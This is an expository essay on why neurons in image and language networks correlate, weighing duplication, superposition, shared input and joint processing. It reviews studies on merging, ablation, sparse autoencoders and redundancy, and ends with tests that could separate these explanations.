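If correlated neurons are duplicates, it should be possible to merge them with little loss. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that does this for ReLU neurons in the same layer. It subtracts each neuron's average activation and compares the results by cosine similarity, which after this subtraction is the same as Pearson's r. If the similarity of A and B passes a threshold, the method approximates B as a multiple of A plus an offset:

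B ≈ αA + β

It then removes B. If a later neuron had weights a on A and b on B, its weight on A becomes a + αb, and its constant increases by βb.

How much a merge costs depends on more than the correlation. Suppose we replace A and B with their average and add up their outgoing weights. The later neuron's input then changes by

aA + bB − (a + b)(A + B)/2 = (a − b)(A − B)/2

The merge is therefore harmless if either the activations or the outgoing weights are equal. In the earlier example with weights of 100 and −100, the expression equals y, so merging the two neurons would remove the pair's entire contribution, even though their r is 0.99995.

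This may help explain a result from Kuniya and Ohkubo's *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (October 2026). They used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. They grouped neurons either by their activations on 10,000 training images or by their incoming and outgoing weights, then replaced each group with one neuron without retraining the networks afterwards.

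Merging kept accuracy higher than removing the neurons with the smallest weights, especially under strong compression. The best method grouped neurons by weights and then fitted each replacement neuron to the group's average activation. When few neurons remained, grouping by activations gave lower accuracy than grouping by weights. The pattern was similar but less distinct on pictures of clothing. Kuniya and Ohkubo suggest that grouping by activations did worse because activations on a sample of inputs contain only part of the relevant information. Another possible reason is that only the weight-based grouping used the outgoing weights, which, by the formula above, matter as much as the activations.

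Similar activations were the worse guide to which neurons to merge, which is awkward for the duplication view. But this was not a clean test of correlation, because Kuniya and Ohkubo standardised the activations across neurons for each picture, not across pictures for each neuron. Two neurons with an r of 1 but different scales could therefore end up in different groups. The networks also used sigmoid neurons, whose activations always lie between 0 and 1, instead of ReLU.

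Their experiments also don't test merging neurons at random. They did test random pruning, but pruning discards a neuron's contribution, whereas merging keeps some of it and fits new weights. In a layer with diffused redundancy, fitting those weights might preserve much of the accuracy whichever neurons are merged. If merging random groups of the same sizes worked nearly as well, successful merging would not be evidence that the merged neurons were duplicates.

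## The case that features are spread across neurons

Diffused redundancy casts doubt on comparing individual neurons, as all the views so far do, because it shows that a layer can spread information so widely that few particular neurons matter. If one neuron carries parts of several features, and one feature occupies many neurons, then r measures the correlation between two mixtures of features. It can be near zero even when the neurons share features. On this view, anyone who wants to know whether a network processes eyes and snouts together should first work out how the layer represents each of them, rather than compare pairs of neurons.

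### Superposition

The main reason to expect such mixtures is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If a layer's activations are coordinates in a space, a feature can be a direction in that space. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions overlap. Anything that reads one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

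Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then restore it:

h = Wx

restored x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. A network with five features and two hidden numbers kept only the two most important features when the features were usually active. When the features were equally important and each was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, the network kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon.

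Rare features can share one hidden number because they are seldom active together. Suppose the number stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, if the features are independent, the ReLU readout recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance at p = 0.01, while the best linear readout recovers only half at any p.

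### Correlated features in superposition

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always switched on together, like fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. The networks tended to give such features perpendicular directions, so that the features did not interfere. When there was too little room for that, the networks placed the features close together, so that the interference was positive. With even less room, they merged two features a and b into (a + b)/√2 and did not represent the difference. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions, because ReLU removes negative interference.

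This is a problem for the joint-processing view. If image networks behave the same way, a group of neurons may represent both fur and windows because the two rarely appear together, and the network may never combine them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this incidental interference and distinguishes it from structural interference, where related features share part of the space because their relationship matters.

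Newer evidence suggests that correlated features can benefit from overlapping. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to compress and then restore lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The networks arranged words partly by how often they occurred together, so that "December" helped to restore "Christmas". The networks restored "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word on the list, but the other words improved the result in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative constant kept the networks from wrongly adding it.

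The arrangement depended on how many hidden numbers the network had. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six hidden numbers arranged the features in the same circle, while those with six to ten put them in opposite pairs. Penalising large weights also made arrangements that follow the correlations more likely. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each arrangement occurs, and their networks only had to reproduce word lists.

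Using "December" as evidence for "Christmas" is arguably a form of joint processing, so these results give that view some support. But they concern overlap between feature directions, which doesn't necessarily produce correlated neurons.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features, which researchers call polysemanticity, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each stored on its own neuron. Rotating the features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers each feature exactly. Random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron, and training can leave them there.

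Superposition is therefore a stronger claim than polysemanticity. Establishing it requires showing that feature directions overlap and that a readout can still recover the features, ideally more features than there are neurons. Listing the different things that excite a neuron isn't enough.

### How shared features add up to r

If activations are weighted sums of features, we can calculate what r measures. Write

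A = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

B = b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

Independent features have no covariance with one another, so in the earlier formula for correlated inputs only the terms for shared features remain:

cov(A, B) = a₁b₁ var(f₁) + a₂b₂ var(f₂) + …

One pair of neurons can share a larger fraction of its features than another pair and still have a lower correlation. Suppose every feature has a variance of 1. If A = f₁ + f₂ and B = f₁ − f₂, the neurons share both features, but the features' contributions to the covariance cancel, so r is 0. If A and B instead each carry five equally weighted features and share only one, the covariance is 1 and each variance is 5, so r is 0.2.

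The pentagon gives the same result as the first pair. If its first corner lies along neuron A's axis, the weights are:

| Feature | Weight on A | Weight on B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.29 |

The neurons share four features, and the products add up to zero. The pentagon is one case of a more general result. Shi and colleagues show that, for features of equal length, the total squared overlap between directions is smallest when WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. If the features are also independent and have equal variances, WWᵀ is proportional to the covariance matrix of the hidden neurons, so no two neurons are correlated when interference between features is smallest.

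Random mixtures of features also give small correlations, as the earlier example showed. If 512 neurons carry random mixtures of 5,000 independent features, the typical size of r is about 0.014, even though every pair of neurons shares all 5,000. With 10,000 pictures, r would typically vary by about 0.01 from chance alone. Superposition could therefore explain why most pairs in a wide layer look unrelated.

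The idea that features are spread across neurons explains strong correlations less well. If two neurons each carry ten independent, equally weighted features, with the same signs in both, they must share seven to reach an r of 0.7. The most strongly correlated pairs in Chouman and colleagues' classifier must therefore share most of their weighted features, unless the features themselves are correlated.

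Two neurons that share no features can also correlate because their features do, as happened with the neurons that added up different pixels. If two neurons each carry five features and share none, but all ten features correlate with one another at 0.05, the correlation between the neurons is r = 0.21, practically the same as for the pair that shared one feature in five.

### Rotating the correlations away

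A more radical objection is that r depends on which axes we use to describe a layer. Suppose A and B have a variance of 1 and an r of 0.8, and replace them with

P = (A + B)/√2

Q = (A − B)/√2

P has a variance of 1.8, Q has a variance of 0.2, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A and B can be recovered exactly from P and Q, because A = (P + Q)/√2 and B = (P − Q)/√2. A later neuron that receives 3A + B could receive (4P + 2Q)/√2 instead and get the same number for every picture.

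Rotating a layer's axes onto its principal components makes every pairwise correlation zero, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. The layer can therefore carry the same information and lead to the same outputs with strong correlations or none, so correlations alone can't show what the layer represents or how later layers use it.

The usual reply is that the neurons' axes are not arbitrary, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the pre-activations of A and B are 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we rotate first, P is 0 and Q is √2. ReLU changes neither, so rotating back gives 1 and −1. Applying ReLU to P and Q instead of A and B would therefore change what the network computes. When a network's design singles out axes in this way, Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis.

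*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that when a ReLU was added to the hidden layer of its toy networks, many neurons came to represent a single feature each. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and each feature was typically spread across a set of neurons. The paper cautions that this result may not carry over to other networks, because the toy networks did not benefit from the extra ReLU and bypassed it when possible. But some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, do correspond to clear features such as curves.

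ReLU also disrupts the cancellation between f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Suppose the two features are independent and each equals 1 on 1 per cent of pictures and 0 on the rest. When only f₂ is active, the second neuron outputs 0 after ReLU instead of −1, which removes the negative part of the covariance and raises r from 0 to 0.70. The sum over shared features is exact only before ReLU, or for neurons that ReLU leaves unchanged.

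The reply counters the claim that neurons are meaningless units, but it helps less with interpreting r. A neuron that a threshold acts on can still carry several features, and its correlation with another neuron in the layer will mix those features.

### Interpretable directions in image networks

If features are spread across neurons, some directions that combine neurons should be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 channels over positions, grouped the pictures by their activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then used a separate image-comparison network to score every neuron and direction by how similar its five most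 strongly activating pictures were to each other.

The directions scored higher than the neurons. It was also easier to predict which new pictures would activate a direction than which would activate a neuron, whether the researchers compared pictures by colour, visual structure or class label.

Klindt and colleagues also tested pairs of neurons by putting their activations on the same scale, adding them, and measuring how much more interpretable the sum was than the better of the two neurons. Most sums were worse, but a good fraction were better. More strongly correlated pairs gained slightly more on average, yet some uncorrelated pairs added up to a very interpretable feature. This is the most direct evidence from an image network that searching for highly correlated pairs would miss some meaningful combinations.

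The evidence for superposition is weaker. The method groups pictures that activate the network similarly, then scores directions higher when the pictures that activate them most look similar, which gives directions a built-in advantage over single neurons. Untrained networks also showed a gap between neurons and directions, so learned features can't fully explain it. Features that are rotated relative to the neurons, but not in superposition, could produce the same result.

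Researchers often look for better directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested such autoencoders on toy networks whose true features were known. On average, each feature correlated more strongly with its best-matching autoencoder direction than with its best-matching neuron.

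But researchers who study directions instead of neurons may also find "features" that are products of co-occurrence. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), autoencoders that were allowed too few active directions mixed correlated features together, even when the features' true directions were perpendicular. The mixing was positive for features with a correlation of 0.4 and negative for those with a correlation of −0.4.

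### Computing features through shared codes

Spreading a feature across neurons could also help a network compute it. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that networks do this through feature channel coding. Each feature has a code, which is the set of neurons that become active for it, and the network sends all the inputs needed for that feature to those neurons.

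In one of their examples, a layer has to detect when inputs x₃ and x₆ are both 1. The code consists of neurons 4 and 10, and each of them computes

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

Both neurons are active only when both inputs are on. Other features have other codes, and a neuron can belong to several codes, so its activity alone doesn't show which feature is present. If the codes overlap little, the network can still distinguish the features.

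Adler and colleagues found this pattern in small trained networks, most of them with one hidden layer, by examining the signs of the weights. Most of the tasks were logical formulas, and one was a one-dimensional stand-in for a vision task. The patterns appeared much more often than by chance. As the formulas grew more complex, the network ran out of room for codes and its accuracy broke down.

This partly supports the joint-processing view. Two neurons with the same code share inputs and represent the same feature, so they tend to correlate. If neurons 4 and 10 represented no other feature, their correlation, r, would be 1 and they would look like duplicates. If each represented five features that contributed equally and independently, and they shared only this one, r would be 0.2.

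But neither neuron affects the other. The network combines features x₃ and x₆ inside each neuron separately, even if the two features are uncorrelated. Neurons 4 and 10 take part in a joint computation only if a later neuron has a threshold that requires both to be active, for instance to rule out other features that activate just one of them.

The correlations from such codes might be faint, judging by a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that Shi and colleagues review. A network with 50 hidden neurons learned to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features, so two neurons shared about one feature on average. If the features contributed equally and independently, the correlation between two neurons would be about r = 0.09. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons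 made the second feature the strongest output in every pair tested, so the network did use the codes. However, the codes depended on the training objective. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest.

### Features that occur together and features that combine

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, AAAI 2026) goes further and proposes that the same neurons encode both the identity of features (which ones are present) and their integration (what the network computes from their combination). For example, the network might compute warmth from "fire" and "hearth" but an emergency from "fire" and "forest". Statistics on how often the features occur together can't distinguish these cases.

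Claflin tested the idea on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. He added two components to a sparse autoencoder, one that takes weighted sums of its features and one that multiplies features in pairs. Only the second component can capture joint effects. Training all the parts together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 per cent compared with the autoencoder alone.

Most of this improvement does not require joint effects. When Claflin put the reconstructed activations back into the language model, the weighted sums alone reduced the distortion of its predictions by 50.9 per cent. Adding the products increased the reduction only to 51.9 per cent, although the products alone reduced the distortion by 8.6 per cent. The added components also make up about a third of the combined system's 496 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from the system's size.

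An intervention gives more direct support. Claflin changed the activation of one integration feature and measured the effect on words that were formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The combined effect of formality and emotion differed from the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because it comes from one feature, picked from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these conditions.

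## Tests that separate the explanations

Claflin's comparison of a combined effect with the sum of the separate effects also works for two neurons, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing where their correlation comes from. Tests that take less compute can narrow this down first by checking whether the correlation depends on the labels or the pictures, whether the neurons share input, and whether later layers use the pairing.

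### Controls for a correlation

When two neurons have an r of 0.8 over a set of photographs, the simplest check is to recompute r within each class, on photographs not used to train the network or choose the pair. The correlation should fall to near zero if differences between classes produced it, and stay high if the neurons are duplicates, at least while the classes contain enough variation to measure. No firm prediction follows from the joint-processing view, since Engel's AND rule gave a positive r over all patterns and a slightly negative one among patterns with the same answer.

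Other controls change the network or the pictures:

- An untrained network of the same design, run on the same pictures, shows how much correlation arises without learning.
- A network trained on shuffled labels shows how much arises without meaningful classes.
- Scrambled pictures separate simple image statistics from shapes. Phase scrambling keeps the average correlation between pixels at each distance but destroys the objects. Shuffling small patches keeps the textures but destroys their arrangement.

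A drop in the correlation on scrambled pictures is ambiguous, because the network never saw such pictures in training and one of the neurons may have stopped responding.

"Shuffled labels" can also mean a weaker test, shuffling the labels after training. This leaves every activation unchanged, so every r over the full set of pictures also stays the same. The test only shows what a measure that uses labels would give by chance. For example, with 5,000 pictures in 100 random groups, the group averages account for about 2 per cent of a neuron's variance.

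Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, used both untrained networks and labels shuffled after training. They trained three convolutional designs (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) five times each on CIFAR-100. For each channel, they converted its correlation (r) with every other channel in the layer to mutual information, using the formula for normally distributed activations, and treated the average as the channel's overlap with its peers.

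Researchers linked the most strongly correlated tenth of channel pairs in ResNet-18 and measured modularity, or how clearly the links formed separate groups. They did the same for pairs that together predicted the network's confidence better than either channel alone. The correlation links formed clearer groups, but the difference in modularity was already 0.138 before training and only 0.149 after it. Distinct groups of correlated channels are therefore weak evidence that learning produced them. Training did raise the average number of other channels needed to account for a channel, from 3.1 to 4.3.

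### Tracing shared input

Similar incoming weights suggest that two neurons share input, but their covariance also includes terms from different upstream neurons that correlate with each other. Interventions on the previous layer can separate these two sources of covariance. Suppose neuron A adds the upstream neurons X and Y, and neuron B adds X and Z. Each upstream neuron has a variance of 1, Y and Z have a correlation of 0.2, and X is uncorrelated with both.

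| Intervention | r between A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Set X to its mean | 0.2 |
| Shuffle X, Y and Z separately across the pictures | 0.5 |

Setting X to its mean removes the shared input and leaves only the correlation that comes from Y and Z occurring together. Shuffling stops Y and Z from varying together, but A and B still receive the same X on every run. If co-occurrence in the pictures were the whole explanation, r would fall to zero after shuffling. These figures are for pre-activations. If the previous layer spreads its features over many neurons, shuffling also breaks up the features, so the result is about shared neurons, not shared features.

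In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) traced inputs this way in two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For a given neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, then looked for the set of neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that list most. Because there are too many possible sets to try them all, they ranked the neurons by integrated gradients, a method that raises an activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect along the way. By default they kept the top 16. To check the chosen sets, they compared them with 100 random sets of the same size for each of 50 neurons, at three sizes. Removing the chosen sets changed the list more on average in every layer tested, and few random sets did better.

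If two correlated neurons depended on the same 16 upstream neurons, that would be good evidence of shared input. Cao and colleagues grouped neurons whose favourite patches produced similar activations, which tests for shared representation, but they did not compare which upstream neurons each one depended on. The "functional interactions" in their title are estimated effects of one layer's neurons on the next, so they don't show whether two neurons in the same layer interact.

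Their groups affect the network's predictions. Masking the chosen neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet cut accuracy to nearly zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. In ResNet-50, masking groups for pink petals and green backgrounds stopped the network from mistaking other pictures for bees. But random neurons are a weak baseline because the method selects for influential neurons. A better comparison would mask equally influential neurons from different groups.

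Correlation and shared input were compared more directly by looking at sensitivity to individual pixels.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 249 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They grouped the neurons in each layer by the absolute value of r, and separately by how similarly they reacted to small changes in each pixel. The two groupings agreed fairly well in trained networks but not in untrained ones, so in these networks training made strongly correlated neurons more likely to respond to the same pixels.

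### Exchanging values within a class

Even if two neurons share input, later layers may not use the correlation between them. We can test this by shuffling one neuron's values among pictures of the same class. Suppose neurons A and B both output 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four pictures of dogs. If we shuffle B's values to 3, 1, 4 and 2, B's average for dogs is still 2.5, but its correlation with A drops from 1 to 0. Running the later layers on the shuffled values shows whether the network's output depends on how the two neurons' values are paired.

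Exchanging B alone is not a clean test, because it also separates B from every other neuron in the layer. A better design compares two conditions:

1. Exchange A and B together, so that each dog receives both values from the same other dog.
2. Exchange A and B separately, so that each dog receives the two values from different dogs.

Both conditions separate the pair from the rest of the layer and keep all class averages. Only the second breaks the link between A and B, so a difference in accuracy must come from that link.

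Suppose A = s + b and B = b, where s is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and b is the picture's brightness, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The network answers "dog" if A − B is positive. Over equal numbers of dogs and cats, the correlation between A and B is 0.89. B alone carries no information about the class, but the network uses it to cancel the brightness in A. The network scores 100 per cent with the original values and when A and B are exchanged together, but only 64 per cent when they are exchanged separately.

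Breaking the correlation can also improve accuracy. If both neurons equal s + b, where b is brightness, and the network adds them, exchanging them separately raises accuracy from 69 to 76 per cent because the two brightness values partly average out. The test should therefore show no change or an improvement when a later neuron adds exact duplicates.

The exchange resembles the shuffling that Golledge and colleagues applied to recordings from brain cells, except that the network's own later layers process the result. None of the image-network studies in this section ran this test. In a convolutional layer, it requires exchanging whole maps, which changes where features appear. It also preserves the relationship between A and B across classes, so it can't rule out that the network uses them together to tell dogs from cats. A drop in accuracy shows that the network uses the link between the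 neurons, but not that they interact, since the network could be using A − B, which is just a weighted sum.

### Measuring effects on the output

Lange and colleagues also grouped the same neurons by their downstream effects, in two ways. The first used how similarly the neurons affected the network's output scores. The second used the second derivative of the error, which measures how much a small change in one neuron alters the effect of another. Both groupings agreed only weakly with the grouping by correlation, and training increased the agreement only slightly. This is strong evidence against treating correlated neurons as groups that work together, although it comes from small networks trained on a simple dataset. The second derivative also misses some interactions. In a ReLU network, the output scores change linearly until a neuron switches on or off, so small changes don't show what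 a larger one would do.

Another approach is to look for patterns in neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. A simple measure of a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activation has on the output. Two neurons whose activations have a correlation of 1 can have opposite contributions if one raises the output and the other lowers it.

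In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call their version of this CODEC. They ran ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and used integrated gradients to calculate each channel's contribution to the highest class score. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find modes, sets of channels that tend to contribute on the same pictures. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to activations.

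Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations in every layer they measured. Contribution modes also matched ImageNet classes more closely than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. They then removed the most heavily weighted channels of the mode that best matched a class. For black widow spiders, removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, reducing accuracy took fewer removals with contribution modes than with activation modes. Contribution modes also did better in the opposite test, which kept only the selected channels.

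Activations therefore leave out information that matters for the output. But channels can contribute on the same pictures without interacting, for instance when both support the same class. Integrated gradients also divides the output into parts that sum to it. When A and B are both 1, the earlier neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5) outputs 0.5, and the method assigns 0.25 to each input, an equal split like the one it would give for a plain sum. Only a comparison between pictures reveals the interaction, because A's contribution drops to zero when B is off.

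Safaai and colleagues tried to remove correlations during training by penalising the average overlap between channels in a ResNet-18. Unlike the DeCov penalty, theirs does not depend on the scale of the activations. The overlap fell by 67 per cent, while accuracy went from 77.36 to 77.48 per cent, though they ran each setting only once. The result suggests that a network can do without most of its correlations, but a network trained normally may still use the ones it has.

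### From deleting neurons to measuring interaction

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) reported that removing "cat neurons", which respond only to cats, did no more damage to an image network than removing neurons with no obvious preference. The full study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), found that a neuron's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to the damage from removing it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in an MNIST network and −0.428 in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

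Morcos and colleagues also removed increasingly large random sets of neurons. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. With dropout, memorising networks kept their accuracy until the share of removed neurons reached the dropout rate used in training, and then declined quickly. This would make sense if these networks had made just enough copies to survive dropout. Lange and colleagues later found that dropout made groups of neurons behave like near copies of one another.

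These experiments measured the effects of single neurons and of large sets. To test whether a particular pair interacts, one has to remove each neuron alone and then both:

interaction = accuracy with both removed − accuracy with A removed − accuracy with B removed + full accuracy

If the two losses simply add up, the result is 0. The table shows two invented cases, with accuracy in per cent.

| Pair | Full accuracy | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
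|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 90 | 88 | 88 | 60 | 60 − 88 − 88 + 90 = −26 |
| Exclusive-or | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 − 50 − 50 + 100 = 50 |

When the two neurons are duplicates, removing either one lowers the score by only 2 points because the other carries the same information, but removing both lowers it by 30. In the second case, A and B are independent bits, each 0 or 1 equally often, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Losing either bit reduces the network to guessing, and losing both does no further harm, so the interaction is large even though r is 0.

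### Redundancy and synergy

The two cases also illustrate redundancy and synergy. If A and B are both exact copies of a yes-or-no answer, each carries one bit of information about the answer, and together they still carry one bit, one less than the sum of their individual amounts. In the exclusive-or case, neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer, but together they carry one bit, one more than the sum.

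Subtracting the sum of the two neurons' individual information from their joint information gives only synergy minus redundancy, not the amount of each. Suppose the answer consists of two bits. Neurons A and B both carry the first bit, and each also carries one of two independent bits whose exclusive-or is the second bit of the answer. Each neuron then has one bit of information about the answer, and together they have two. The difference is 0, although the pair has one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

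Separating the explanations requires a definition of redundancy, and the results depend on which one is used. In their main analysis, Safaai and colleagues define redundancy as the smaller of the two neurons' individual amounts of information about the task. This definition does not use the correlation between the neurons, so two independent neurons can count as redundant. Synergy is then the information the pair provides beyond that of the more informative neuron, including any independent information from the other. Their estimates also rely on linear prediction, which would give the exclusive-or pair a synergy of 0. When they repeated the analysis with another definition that does not assume normal distributions, redundancy about the task was again only weakly related to overlap between channels, with a correlation of about −0.2 pooled across layers and about 0.35 in a summary of correlations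 within layers.

### Ceilings, floors and ways of removing a neuron

Two neurons can interact in their effect on accuracy even when their effects on the network's output simply add. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 3 points on every picture, and neurons A and B each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either leaves a lead of 1, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Removing both turns the lead into −1, and accuracy falls to 0. The interaction in accuracy is 0 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −100, but in the lead it is −1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 0. A negative interaction in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that A and B are copies, since they could instead detect fur and ears, either of which is enough to recognise a dog.

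The opposite problem occurs near chance. If a ten-class network's accuracy falls from 90 to 15 per cent when it loses either neuron, it has little room to fall further when the network loses both. If it then falls to 10 per cent, the interaction is 70 points, which looks like strong synergy. Repeating the calculation with the class scores instead of accuracy helps to rule out such effects. The interaction would remain in the exclusive-or case.

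The result also depends on how one removes a neuron. If A is close to 10 on every picture, setting it to zero removes a large constant from the next layer's input, and the damage may have little to do with the information A carries. Setting A to its mean avoids this problem. But a neuron that outputs 100 on 1 per cent of pictures and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. If an interaction changes sign between the two methods, it is not good evidence for any of the explanations.

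*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a neuron only tests a network that trained with it. A network that never had the neuron might have found another solution. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a follow-up to the DeepMind work in which removing neurons cumulatively suggested that selective neurons are useful after all. Redundancy may have hidden their effect when neurons were removed one at a time.

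### Replacing a channel from its peers

A more specific test for duplicates is to replace a neuron with a prediction from the others. Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured how much the network's error (its loss) rose. They then replaced each channel with a weighted sum of eight others from its layer. Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the replacement lowered it in 84.3 per cent of cases and typically reversed 68.7 per cent of the increase.

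The replacement worked better for channels that their peers predicted well (a rank correlation of 0.42). This still held among channels with similar information about the task, though less strongly (0.22). The channels' information about the task did not predict recovery in that comparison. These results support redundancy shared among several channels more than redundancy between pairs of duplicates. Eight randomly chosen peers would be a useful baseline, as random groups would be for merging.

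The overlap calculated from r predicted damage much less accurately. Together with a measure of how much input variation a channel passes on, it explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in damage. When Safaai and colleagues paired channels that matched on that input measure, the channel with more overlap did less damage in 55.3 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

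Overlap was also a weak indicator of the channels' roles in the task. Grouping channels by input variation and overlap produced groups that barely matched those based on the channels' information about the network's confidence in the correct class. The agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

Safaai and colleagues also pruned many channels at once and then briefly retrained the networks. In all three designs, pruning by their best scores based on input variation and overlap preserved more accuracy than pruning by their best scores based on task information. But in a wider comparison on VGG-16, removing channels at random worked better than both, scoring 0.523 on their measure of retained accuracy, compared with 0.483 and 0.448. Successful pruning after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the removed channels were duplicates. The study did not remove channels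 in pairs, so it doesn't show whether strongly correlated channels interact.

### Predictions of the four views

The table gives the predictions for a strongly correlated pair when only one view is right. Real pairs may combine several explanations.

| Test | Joint processing | Class and image statistics | Duplication | Features spread over neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r within a class, on new pictures | No firm prediction | Near zero if labels are the cause, but may persist if brightness or pose is | Stays high | Varies with the features present in the class |
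| r in an untrained network | Weaker | Similar if pixel statistics are the cause | Weaker, unless the design itself creates redundancy | May be similar, since random weights also mix features |
| r after shuffling upstream neurons separately | Remains if the neurons share input | Near zero | Stays high | Partly remains |
| Exchanging A and B separately instead of together | Accuracy falls if the network uses their link within classes | No change | No change or an improvement | Little change for one pair |
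| Replacing A with a prediction from B | Accuracy falls if A carries something B lacks | Little harm if only class averages matter | No harm | Needs many neurons, not just B |
| Interaction, checked in class scores as well as accuracy | Not zero in either | Near zero in scores | Negative in accuracy, often zero in scores | Small for pairs, possibly larger for groups or directions |
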